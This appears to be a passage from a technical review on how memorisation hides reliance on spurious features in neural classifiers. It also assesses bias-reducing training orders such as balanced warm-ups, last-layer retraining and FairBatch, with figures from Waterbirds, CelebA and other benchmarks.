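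Recent training data can strongly affect a group's accuracy without the network memorising recent members of the group. The census networks of Ganesh and colleagues showed a strong recency effect but were far too small to memorise most of their records, so the effect must have another cause, such as the shift in cutoffs suggested earlier. In larger networks that fit every training example, an example's position in the training order might affect both the cutoff and what the network memorises, and measuring group accuracy alone could not separate the two effects.

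## How memorisation can hide reliance on a spurious feature

A network that memorises its exceptions can fit every training example without learning the feature that would classify new ones correctly. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that the network learns the spurious feature first, because it is easier, and gets most of the examples right. Nearly all the remaining errors are on minority examples. The network can correct them by learning the core feature, which would also help with new examples, or by using details peculiar to each example, such as a particular branch behind a duck. If those details are enough to bring the training loss close to zero, the gradients become too small to make the network learn the core feature. Batch learning makes this possible because it repeats the same few exceptions in every epoch.

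### The same training loss with and without the core feature

Bayat and colleagues demonstrate the effect on artificial data with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input contains a core feature that follows the label, a spurious feature that agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples, and random numbers that differ for every example. They multiply the spurious feature by 5 so that the classifier learns it faster.

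Without the random numbers, the classifier relied on the spurious feature at first. Its errors on minority examples then led it to rely on the core feature instead, and it ended up classifying new examples from both groups correctly. With the random numbers, it also reached zero training loss, but it did so by memorising the minority examples, and it failed on new minority examples.

A simplified version shows how much noise this takes. Suppose there are 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the core feature is exactly ±1 and the spurious feature exactly ±5, and each example's noise is at right angles to every other's. A linear classifier trained with the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin separator whatever the order of the examples, so we can calculate where it ends up. In the table, the noise strength is the squared length of an example's noise, and a negative output is a wrong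 answer:

| Noise strength | Output in training, both groups | Part due to core feature | Size of spurious part | New majority example | New minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.59 | −0.49 |

The training outputs are the same in every row, so these classifiers all have the same training loss and accuracy. Above a noise strength of about 474, however, the classifier gets every new minority example wrong. At a noise strength of 1,000, its output for a minority example in the training set is the sum of 0.28 from the core feature, −0.56 from the spurious feature and 1.28 from the example's own noise. A new minority example has different noise, so it loses the 1.28, and the remaining −0.28 gives the wrong prediction.

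Bayat and colleagues also prove a theorem about linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss and a weight decay of λ. The number of examples n grows without limit, λ shrinks to zero slowly enough that λ√n still grows, and the spurious feature agrees with more than 50.1% of training labels. The classifier then gets every training example right. If the noise shrinks to zero, it labels new examples by the core feature. If the noise stays above some fixed level, it labels every new example by the spurious feature, provided that

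d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ√(d/m)

Here d is the number of noise features, σ is the size of the noise in each, γ is the scale of the spurious feature and m is the number of majority examples. The first condition keeps the noise vectors of different examples nearly at right angles to each other, and the second makes the spurious feature quick to learn.

The first condition looks too weak. If the classifier gets new minority examples wrong, it must rely on noise alone to fit every minority example in the training set, and with d random noise features it can do that for only about 2d examples. If 10% of the n training examples are minority examples, d must be at least about n/20, which is far more than log n in a large dataset. Photographs easily contain enough detail for this, but ten census features do not, at least for a linear classifier.

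### Larger models can cancel the benefit of upweighting

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of increasing model size. They gave minority examples more weight in the loss so that all four groups counted equally. On CelebA, they trained image networks with widths from 1 to 96 to recognise blond hair. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network.

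| Dataset and model | Worst-group accuracy in training | Worst-group accuracy in testing |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA, wide enough to fit everything | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds, 90 features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, enough features to fit everything | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose one of the larger models.

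Without extra weight on minority examples, models of every size had low worst-group accuracy, below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds, so size was not the original cause. A small model can't memorise the minority examples, so upweighting them forces it to find a feature that works for both groups. A large model can reduce the same loss by memorising them. If a linear classifier can separate the data, training approaches the same maximum-margin separator with or without the group weights.

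Sagawa and colleagues use the length of the weights to explain which feature a classifier relies on. The maximum-margin separator has the shortest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Memorising an example adds length, so training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. In their model, the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. If the core feature's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the feature points to the wrong label for about 16% of examples. In a dataset of 1,000 birds with 50 exceptions, a classifier that used only the core feature would have to memorise at least about 160 birds, while one that used only the background would have to memorise 50.

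More precisely, they prove bounds on the squared length of the two kinds of separator:

using only the spurious feature: at most a constant + constant × (minority examples ÷ noise strength)

using only the core feature: at least constant × (all examples ÷ noise strength)

If the minority is small enough, the first is shorter. Their main theorem, which covers separators that mix the two features, shows that with enough noise features, worst-group error is at least two thirds, whereas a classifier with no noise features and equally weighted groups can keep it below a quarter. The proof requires at least 100 minority examples, making up at most one in 2,001 of the total, so the dataset must have about 200,000 examples or more. The theorem supports the explanation but does not cover Waterbirds, where one example in 20 belongs to a minority group.

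In Bayat and colleagues' model, a classifier can favour the spurious feature even when the core feature is perfectly reliable, because the core feature's values are smaller. In the simplified example above, a classifier that uses only the core feature needs a squared length of 1. One that uses only the spurious feature needs 0.04, plus 4 divided by the noise strength for each of the 100 exceptions, which totals 0.44 at a noise strength of 1,000 and 4.04 at 100. Sagawa and colleagues had suggested that something like this might happen with core features that are accurate but need large weights.

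Their argument also suggested a remedy. If training favours models that memorise less, removing majority examples should help, because a model that uses the core feature would then have less to memorise. They discarded majority examples at random until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data and 4.6% of Waterbirds. With this smaller training set, larger models did better than small ones on the worst group as well as on average. A large CelebA network reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the small network trained on all the data with upweighting. Strong weight decay also helped large models trained with upweighting, by preventing them from fitting every example.

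### Memorisation-aware training

Both remedies require group labels. Bayat and colleagues avoid this during training by using predictions from networks that haven't seen the example. Such a network can't have memorised it, so an error suggests that the example goes against the spurious feature. They train two networks on random halves of the data, and each makes predictions for the other half. They then turn the predictions into probabilities that reflect how often each predicted label is right, and add the logarithms of these probabilities to the final network's outputs:

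loss = −log softmax(f(x) + log p(x)), taken at the right label

Here, f(x) is the final network's output for each label, p(x) contains the held-out probabilities, and softmax turns a list of outputs into probabilities. After training, the developer uses only f(x).

Suppose the two networks classify the 1,000 birds of the first section only by background. Then 95% of the birds they classify as landbirds are landbirds. A waterbird on land starts with a disadvantage of log 19, or 2.94, which the final network must overcome before the loss becomes small. A waterbird on water starts with an equally large advantage. The birds' effects on the background weight therefore cancel from the beginning of training, while every bird still moves the network towards using the bird feature. In standard training, the effects on the background weight cancel only after the network has learned the background.

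The table gives results from models that Bayat and colleagues selected using group labels in the validation set. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" are the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard | Worst group, memorisation-aware | Average, standard | Average, memorisation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
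| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

Logit correction and automatic feature reweighting did better on Waterbirds, reaching 90.5% and 90.4% according to their own papers. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from shifting the outputs. Another method uses the same held-out predictions to guess the groups, then minimises the loss of the worst one. Without any group labels, both methods scored 88.1% on Waterbirds, and on CelebA this method scored 89.1%, against 89.9% for the one that shifts the outputs. Finding the minority examples may therefore matter more than what the developer does with them.

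Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting the outputs changes the solution that training converges to, while reweighting examples does not. However, they demonstrated this with a shift that grows with the weights. The shift in memorisation-aware training stays fixed, so in a linear classifier that can separate the data, its effect would shrink as the weights grew, and very long training would end at the usual maximum-margin separator. In practice, Bayat and colleagues stop training when validation accuracy stops improving.

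They also estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds. After standard training, the scores were higher for minority groups than for majority ones. After memorisation-aware training, they were lower overall and similar across groups. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't prove that less memorisation caused the better accuracy. A network that learns to recognise the birds can classify an image of a waterbird on land without having trained on that image, so the image's memorisation score falls as a result.

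### Switching off parts of a network

You et al. looked for where a network stores its memorised examples. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network on Waterbirds, then switched off up to three of its channels, each of which detects one pattern across the whole image. They chose the channels with the largest gradients or the largest weights. Accuracy on the training images changed by up to 12.0 percentage points for minority groups and up to 2.2 for majority groups. They conclude that a few critical channels memorise the minority examples, and that this causes the poor test accuracy.

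The network had not memorised most of these examples, however:

| Group | Training images | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.0% |

This network relied on the background, but memorisation did little to hide it. The network classified 127 of the 240 minority images correctly in training. If the training and test images are alike, it would have got about 98 right without having seen them, so memorisation accounts for only about 29. It misclassified the other 113, and anyone checking accuracy by group during training would have noticed those errors.

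Other networks fit the account of Bayat and colleagues better, such as the one that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found, across several datasets, that models often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did badly on those groups in testing.

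The critical channels might still hold the 29 or so memorised images. If so, switching them off should reduce accuracy on training images but not on new ones. For waterbirds on land, switching off the three channels with the largest weights changed training accuracy by 10.7 points, or six images, and test accuracy by only 0.3. But for landbirds on water, it changed training accuracy by 1.6 points and test accuracy by 2.2, the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation.

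Minority examples may also be easy to disturb because they lie close to the decision boundary. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) reports that removing parts of a face recognition network reduces accuracy most in groups with large gradients, whose members tend to lie close to the boundary. A small change to the network can move such examples across it, whether or not the network memorised them. Switching off randomly chosen channels would help to distinguish this explanation from memorisation.

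You et al. then fine-tuned their networks to give similar internal results with and without the critical channels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA. But the fine-tuning also emphasises difficult examples and uses a different loss. With the usual classification loss, the Waterbirds figure was 71.3%, and with ten epochs of fine-tuning instead of twenty it was 55.0%, lower than before fine-tuning. The gain therefore can't be attributed to removing memorisation alone.

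### Blurring the images

A simpler test disturbs the images instead of the network. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) blurred the Waterbirds training images and counted how often a fully trained network changed its prediction. The prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, the two minority groups, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups. Kumar argues that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule and fits minority images through fragile details of each one.

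The network's test accuracy suggests that memorisation is only part of the explanation. The network correctly classified 77.8% of new landbirds on water, which it can't have memorised. If the training images are similar, memorisation can explain its answers for at most about 22% of them, yet blurring changed its answers for 71%. Blurring removes bills and feet as well as incidental details, but leaves the background colour, so many of the changed answers may come from images that the network had classified by the bird itself.

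The test is still useful for finding minority examples without group labels. Kumar divided each class by whether blurring changed the network's answer, then retrained the network, sampling equally from the resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Kumar used one dataset and one seed.

### Giving memorisation its own units

*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) searched for critical units separately for each example. In a network trained on CelebA, the researchers removed units one at a time until the prediction for a chosen photograph changed, while trying to preserve the predictions for a random batch of others. Photographs of blond men required fewer removals than those from other groups. In about 75% of cases, removing the units tied to one blond man's photograph improved test accuracy on the worst group.

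This is stronger evidence of harm than You et al. provide, because it connects particular units to errors on new examples. The two studies used different datasets and chose units differently, which may be why removing units had little effect on minority test accuracy in one study and often improved it in the other.

FairDropout, a training method based on this result, divides the units of one layer into shared units, which every example uses, and private units, of which each example uses its own random selection. The network can store what is peculiar to an example in that example's selection, and the developer switches off all the private units after training. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with the private units on and about 80% with them off.

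In a benchmark without group labels, where the developers also tuned standard training, the gains were smaller on CelebA:

| Dataset | Standard training | FairDropout |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 69.1% | 75.6% |
| Waterbirds | 57.6% | 77.8% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 70.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 68.6% | 70.6% |

Retraining only the last layer on balanced validation data did better on Waterbirds, at 89.0%, and combining the two methods gave 89.9%.

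The method doesn't guarantee that the shared units won't memorise, as Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge. The size of the shared set also matters a lot. On CelebA, with other settings fixed, reducing it from 50% to 20% of the layer raised worst-group accuracy from 56.1% to 71.7%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from using a smaller layer, just as small models did better in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

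### Rare details that spread to other examples

The memorised details discussed so far do no harm to other examples, because they never recur. If a detail does recur, a network can wrongly apply what it memorised to the new example. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, used datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images and added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1.

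One to three marked images were enough to raise this count significantly when the pattern was strong random noise spread over the whole picture. Small marks in a corner generally had a weaker effect. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so normal testing would not have revealed the problem. On test images with the pattern, accuracy fell further once the training data contained between 10 and 100 marked images.

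The researchers found a similar effect with natural photographs. They removed every training image with a particular setting, such as autumn, and then put back ten that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to assign that object's label to other objects in the same setting. Yang and colleagues raised the concern that a network might likewise apply a label to a whole minority group if the group's few members in the training set happen to share it. They did not test this on people.

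Weight decay and random noise added to the inputs weakened the effect without much loss of accuracy, but neither removed it. Clipping gradients helped only when it also reduced accuracy. Larger networks did not always learn the rare patterns more easily. Sagawa and colleagues found something different, but both results can be right, because they studied spurious features that were common in the training data and upweighted the exceptions.

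### When memorisation helps a rare group

In Feldman's long-tail argument, memorising a rare example helps because some new examples resemble it, and common examples provide little information about how to classify such examples. Bayat and colleagues instead assume that the memorised details never recur, and that the majority examples already contain the core feature needed to classify the minority.

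Waterbirds is close to their case because the same kinds of birds appear on both backgrounds. A rare disease that looks unlike any other on an X-ray would be closer to Feldman's case. Many real minority groups probably include both members who differ from the majority only in the spurious feature and members whose other features are unusual.

It also matters whether the network memorises as well as learning the general pattern, or instead of learning it. Bayat and colleagues fitted a curve to noisy data and varied only the strength of the details unique to each point. When the details were weak, the model learned the true curve and used them only to fit the noise, so its predictions for new points stayed accurate. When the details were ten times as strong, it only partly learned the curve.

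| Situation | Effect of memorising | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New examples resemble a rare training example | Improves accuracy on them | Pairs of similar images found by Feldman and Zhang |
| Exceptions share a reliable core feature with the majority | Removes the push to learn it | Simulations by Bayat and colleagues |
| Core feature is noisier than the spurious one | Cancels the benefit of upweighting | Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues |
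| A memorised detail recurs elsewhere | Spreads the wrong label | Marked images of Yang and colleagues |

Limiting memorisation therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the third situation, small models that couldn't memorise still did badly on the worst group unless the researchers upweighted it, and differentially private training often made results worse for small groups.

A high memorisation score does not show which situation applies. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) found that common measures of an example's difficulty depend mostly on the spurious feature. An ordinary waterbird may score higher than a very unusual one just because it appears on land. To score the bird and background separately, they train a network to rely on the spurious feature, then freeze it and train a second network to learn what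 the first one missed. An example's loss in the first network measures how difficult its background is, and its loss in the second measures how difficult the bird is. Standard training on a tenth of Waterbirds, chosen with these scores, gave a worst-group accuracy 11.3 points higher than standard training on the full dataset.

A more direct check would be to retrain without some of the minority examples and test the network on other members of the same group. If accuracy on these falls, the original network had learned something useful from the removed examples. If the retrained network fails only on the removed examples, the original had merely memorised them.

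## Orderings designed to reduce bias

A developer who knows each training example's group can put balanced data, with equal numbers from every group, at the start of training or at the end. Putting it at the start should help only if early training has lasting effects, as in the experiments on critical periods, while putting it at the end should help only if late training can undo the effects of earlier training. Both approaches greatly raise worst-group accuracy on the standard benchmarks. But in the main balanced-first method, training usually stopped before much unbalanced data had been added, so its success is weaker evidence about the effect of order than it seems.

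### Progressive Data Expansion

Deng and colleagues based this method on a theorem about how fast a network learns a core feature and a spurious one. The network has one hidden layer, whose units cube their inputs. Each example contains a core feature of strength β_c, a spurious feature of strength β_s, and random noise. The spurious feature agrees with the label in a share α of the training examples. If x is a hidden unit's weight on one of the features, an early gradient step gives

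new x = x + ηAx²

Here η is the learning rate. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, A lies in these ranges:

spurious feature: from (2α − 1)β_s³ to αβ_s³

core feature: from αβ_c³ to β_c³

Because growth depends on x², a weight that starts growing slightly faster soon grows much faster. After t small steps from x₀, the weight is about x₀/(1 − ηAx₀t), so it barely changes for a long time and then shoots up. In one synthetic experiment, with β_s = 1, β_c = 0.2 and α = 0.98, A is at least 0.96 for the spurious feature and at most 0.008 for the core feature. If the two weights start equal, the core weight has grown by less than 1% when the spurious weight shoots up. The theorem covers training only up to about this point.

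The classifier learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature whenever β_c³ is less than (2α − 1)β_s³. With 95% agreement, as in Waterbirds, this happens even if the core feature is only 4% weaker than the spurious one. When Deng and colleagues swapped the two strengths in the synthetic data, the classifier learned the core feature under standard training despite the 98% agreement.

Balanced data make α equal to ½, so 2α − 1 is zero. Majority and minority examples push the spurious weight in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel. If the network starts to rely on the background, its errors on minority examples grow, so those examples push the weight more strongly, which tends to correct the reliance.

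Training therefore begins with a balanced warm-up. On Waterbirds, the warm-up set has 56 images from each group, or 224 in total. In the settings that Deng and colleagues published with their code, the program trains on these for 140 epochs, then divides the learning rate by 100 and starts adding ten images every ten epochs. It keeps the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

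The table gives worst-group accuracy. GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, gives more weight during training to groups with high loss.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.0% | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| GroupDRO | 86.7% | 86.3% | 69.4% |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.7% |
| Progressive Data Expansion, after warm-up | 86.0% | 87.8% | 67.7% |
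| Progressive Data Expansion, final | 90.3% | 91.0% | 71.5% |

Progressive Data Expansion was also about ten times as fast as GroupDRO on Waterbirds. But the GroupDRO figures come from Deng and colleagues' own runs. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists 91.4% for GroupDRO on Waterbirds, which would put GroupDRO slightly ahead. Its GroupDRO figures for the other two datasets, 88.9% and 69.9%, are still below those for Progressive Data Expansion.

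### How much of the gain comes from order

Training on the balanced subset alone accounts for most of the improvement over standard training. On Waterbirds, it raises worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points, and the full method adds another 3.4. This training leaves out most of the majority examples but uses no special order.

Even the remaining gain may have little to do with adding data. The average Waterbirds run reached its best checkpoint after processing as many images as 8.9 passes through the full dataset, or about 42,700. The warm-up accounts for 31,360 of these. The other 11,300 are enough for only four rounds of additions and part of a fifth, by which time the program had added about 50 images. The same calculation for the other datasets gives:

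| Dataset | Warm-up set | Examples held back | Added by the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 224 | 4,571 | about 50 |
| CelebA | 5,548 | 157,222 | about 50 |
| CivilComments | 13,705 | 255,333 | about 3,600 |

These are estimates from average stopping points, which varied between runs. On Waterbirds, one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 20 to 80 images. Some CelebA runs may have reached their best checkpoint before the first addition. But in every case, the program had added less than 2% of the held-back data. At this pace, adding all the held-back Waterbirds images would take as much computation as about 2,400 passes through the full dataset.

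The final gain on Waterbirds more likely came from cutting the learning rate. When Deng and colleagues added data without cutting the rate, worst-group accuracy was 85.4%, no better than after the warm-up. Cutting the rate to a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth gave 89.4%, 90.3% and 89.5%. A lower rate reduces the noise in the final weights, and it might do the same if training continued on only the 224 balanced images, but they did not report that comparison. Expanding the data faster, by adding 50 images at a time instead of ten, lowered worst-group accuracy to 88.1%.

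The synthetic experiment is better evidence of an effect of order, because there the researchers trained every model to convergence:

| Training on the synthetic data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% |
| Warm-up, then all the data at once, momentum reset | 67.7% |
| Warm-up, then all the data at once | 74.2% |
| Warm-up, then gradual expansion, momentum reset | 92.5% |
| Warm-up, then gradual expansion | 93.0% |

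The warm-up had a large effect even when all the unbalanced data came immediately after it. This is a primacy effect on group accuracy, though in a very simple network. Expanding the training set gradually after the warm-up kept the mix closer to balance for longer, which also changed how often the network was trained on each group.

Deng and colleagues attribute the lasting benefit to momentum, which carries gradients from the warm-up into the expansion stage. But with their momentum coefficient of 0.9, a gradient loses 99% of its influence within 44 steps, and resetting the momentum lowered accuracy by only half a point when expansion was gradual. Accuracy on Waterbirds did fall quickly after the researchers restarted the optimiser, but if the restart also undid the cut in the learning rate, that could explain some of the fall.

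The theorem suggests a simpler explanation. Each weight's growth depends on its square, so a feature learned first has an advantage. On the full synthetic data, the core weight grows faster than the spurious one once it is about 11 times as large, because 0.96/0.008 is 120 and the square root of 120 is about 11. A network that already classifies by the core feature also has a low loss on most new majority examples, so those examples push it only weakly towards the spurious feature.

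### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

The opposite approach, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, begins with standard training on all the data. They then discard the network's last layer, which turns its internal features into a prediction, and train a new one on a small balanced set. To use more of the available data, they train the new layer on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. They also add a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

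Training a new last layer on balanced data works if the network learned the core feature in standard training but gives it too little weight. For example, suppose a network adds 1 for a waterbird's bill and 2 for a water background, and subtracts the same amounts for a landbird's bill and a land background. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified as a landbird. In balanced data, the background matches the label only half the time, so it doesn't help the new last layer predict the label. A layer that uses only the bill classifies all four groups correctly.

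To test whether networks do learn the core feature, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a pretrained image network on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each one on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background:

| Training images with the usual background | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
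| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network could recognise the birds almost as well as the first once the misleading background was removed, even though it had never seen an exception. Adding a network's outputs for the bird alone and the background alone also gave a good approximation of its output for the whole image. A new last layer can therefore reduce the background's contribution to the output while keeping the bird's.

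Pretraining on photographs probably helped here, but it was not essential. In another test, the researchers trained networks from scratch on images with a simple handwritten digit, the spurious feature, in the top half and a harder image, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the digit matched 95% or 99% of the labels, a new last layer could use the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. The main failure came on a dataset of cars and trucks in which the digit matched every label.

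Retraining the last layer on balanced validation data raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. On MultiNLI it reached 74.7%, below GroupDRO's 77.7%. The validation data helps partly because the network has not seen it before. Retraining on balanced training data instead gave 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. Feldman and Zhang's results suggest this may be because the earlier layers have already memorised the exceptions in the training data, so the new last layer can fit them without giving the core feature more weight.

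Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether methods such as GroupDRO learn better features. On Waterbirds, standard training scored 68.8% on the worst group and GroupDRO scored 90.6%. After the researchers retrained the last layer of each network, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, the special training methods beat standard training by at most one or two points once every network had a new last layer. Most of these methods' usual advantage therefore comes from how they weight features in the last layer. Better pretraining made a larger difference. A stronger pretrained network reached 97% on Waterbirds with only standard training and a new last layer.

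### The mix matters more than the retraining

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) proposed retraining the last layer with fewer group labels. Researchers in this area had reported gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself reduced bias. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both training and retraining. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant, and added the held-out examples to the training data for networks that were not retrained.

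Retraining improved worst-group accuracy significantly only when the second stage was better balanced than the first, and reduced it when the second stage was less balanced. The result was also very close to that of a network trained at the second stage's ratio from the beginning, especially on CivilComments. This is strong evidence for recency, but the experiment favours the second stage because discarding the last layer erases what it learned in the first. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so perfect balance was not always best.

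Hill and colleagues first suspected a different mechanism, but their measurements did not support it. They had thought that standard training might make the features of all examples in a class nearly identical, and that retraining on new examples would then find a fairer boundary. The features did not become identical within the usual training time, and the new last layer was still far from the maximum-margin separator after ten times the usual number of steps.

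This result also explains why some methods work without group labels for retraining. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network assigns to the correct label. For example, majority examples might have a p of 0.95 and minority examples a p of 0.05, with 19 times as many majority examples. Setting γ to about 3.3 then gives each minority example 19 times the weight of a majority example, so the two groups have equal total weight.

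Retraining can also correct a loss of accuracy caused by earlier balancing. On CelebA, giving the smaller class more weight throughout training led to poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining only the last layer with balanced classes raised it to about the level of the best class-balancing method.

A new last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found significant gains on several benchmarks when they trained the new classifier on selected features from every layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious features.

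Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit on ImageNet, where networks tend to recognise objects by texture instead of shape. When shape and texture conflicted, the original network classified images by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

### Reweighting that starts late

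A developer can also keep the same examples but change their weights partway through training. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) used standard weights until the last cut in the learning rate, at epoch 160 in one experiment, then weighted each class by the inverse of its size. On a dataset of 437,513 photographs from 8,142 species, this late reweighting lowered the error rate from 42.9% to 36.3%. Adding a loss that requires a wider margin for rare classes lowered it to 32.0%.

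Reweighting from the start of training raised the error rate from 61.5% to 78.7% on a version of CIFAR-100 in which half the classes had a hundredth as many examples as the others. Late reweighting, combined with a loss that enforces the same margin for every class, gave an error rate of 58.9%. The comparison is not exact because the methods use different losses and weighting formulas.

To find out why the delay helps, Cao and colleagues compared the features that networks had learned before the learning rate dropped. They trained a new linear classifier on each set of features, using a large balanced dataset. Features from standard training gave better results than those from reweighted or resampled training. The late stage then mainly adjusts the decision boundary, with a learning rate too small to move the weights far. This agrees with the results on last-layer retraining, although Cao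 and colleagues say they have no full theoretical explanation.

Their experiments concern rare classes, not minority groups within a class. Applying class weights late in training wouldn't directly correct a classifier that confuses waterbirds on land with landbirds, because every waterbird gets the same weight. A developer would need a separate weight for each group. Late class weighting is still in use, and *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) treats it as a representative reweighting method.

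### Adjusting the mix during training

The methods above fix the schedule in advance. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, instead adjust the mix in each batch according to the model's current errors. To equalise true positive rates between two populations, the program draws examples as follows:

- With probability λ, a positive example from the first population.
- With probability p − λ, a positive example from the second, where p is the share of positive examples in the dataset.
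- With probability 1 − p, a negative example from either.

After each epoch, the program raises λ by a small fixed step if the first population has the higher error rate, and lowers λ by the same step if the second does. If the best λ is 0.30 and training starts from 0.20, steps of 0.005 reach it in 20 updates. For a single gap between two populations, Roh and colleagues prove that λ gets within one step of the best value under certain conditions, including that the model is fully trained for the current λ before each update. In practice, they update λ after every epoch and also use the method for several gaps at once.

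The main experiments used logistic regression, a linear classifier, and compared men and women. The gap here is the difference between the overall true positive rate and the rate for whichever sex is further from it. COMPAS is a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and AdultCensus is the older income dataset that ACSIncome replaced.

| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Standard gap | Gap with reweighing | FairBatch accuracy | FairBatch gap |
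|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.1% | 0.239 | 0.137 | 68.1% | 0.022 |
| AdultCensus | 84.5% | 0.054 | 0.134 | 84.4% | 0.011 |

Reweighing uses fixed weights, so it cannot correct itself when it overshoots or undershoots, as happened when Ganesh and colleagues combined it with EqualOrder. FairBatch can reverse its adjustment when the gap between groups changes direction. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy more on AdultCensus, where the gap fell from 0.125 to 0.010 and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.3%.

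These results support choosing the right mix, but they don't show that changing it over time helps. The logistic loss is convex, so with a low enough learning rate, a model trained at the final λ from the beginning should reach almost the same solution. The order could matter more in deep networks. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image networks to recognise age and reduced the largest gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.311 to 0.220 in one and from 0.294 to 0.202 in the other. They did not compare this with a fixed mix at the final ratio.

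### Easy examples first

Curriculum learning orders training examples by difficulty, usually from easy to hard. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tested it in *When Do Curricula Work?* by training more than 25,000 models on four image datasets. They scored each image by how often networks that had not trained on it classified it correctly, which is the second probability in Feldman's memorisation score. Training began with part of the dataset and gradually added the rest. They tried 180 schedules for adding images, each with three orders: easy first, hard first and random.

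None of the three orders significantly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with the usual training time. To allow for luck in picking the best of 180 schedules, the researchers ran standard training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and compared the best group's average with the best schedule's average.

Easy-first order clearly helped when training was cut from the standard 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352. It also helped when some labels were wrong, probably because mislabelled images look difficult and so come late in training. Hard-first order did not help in either case.

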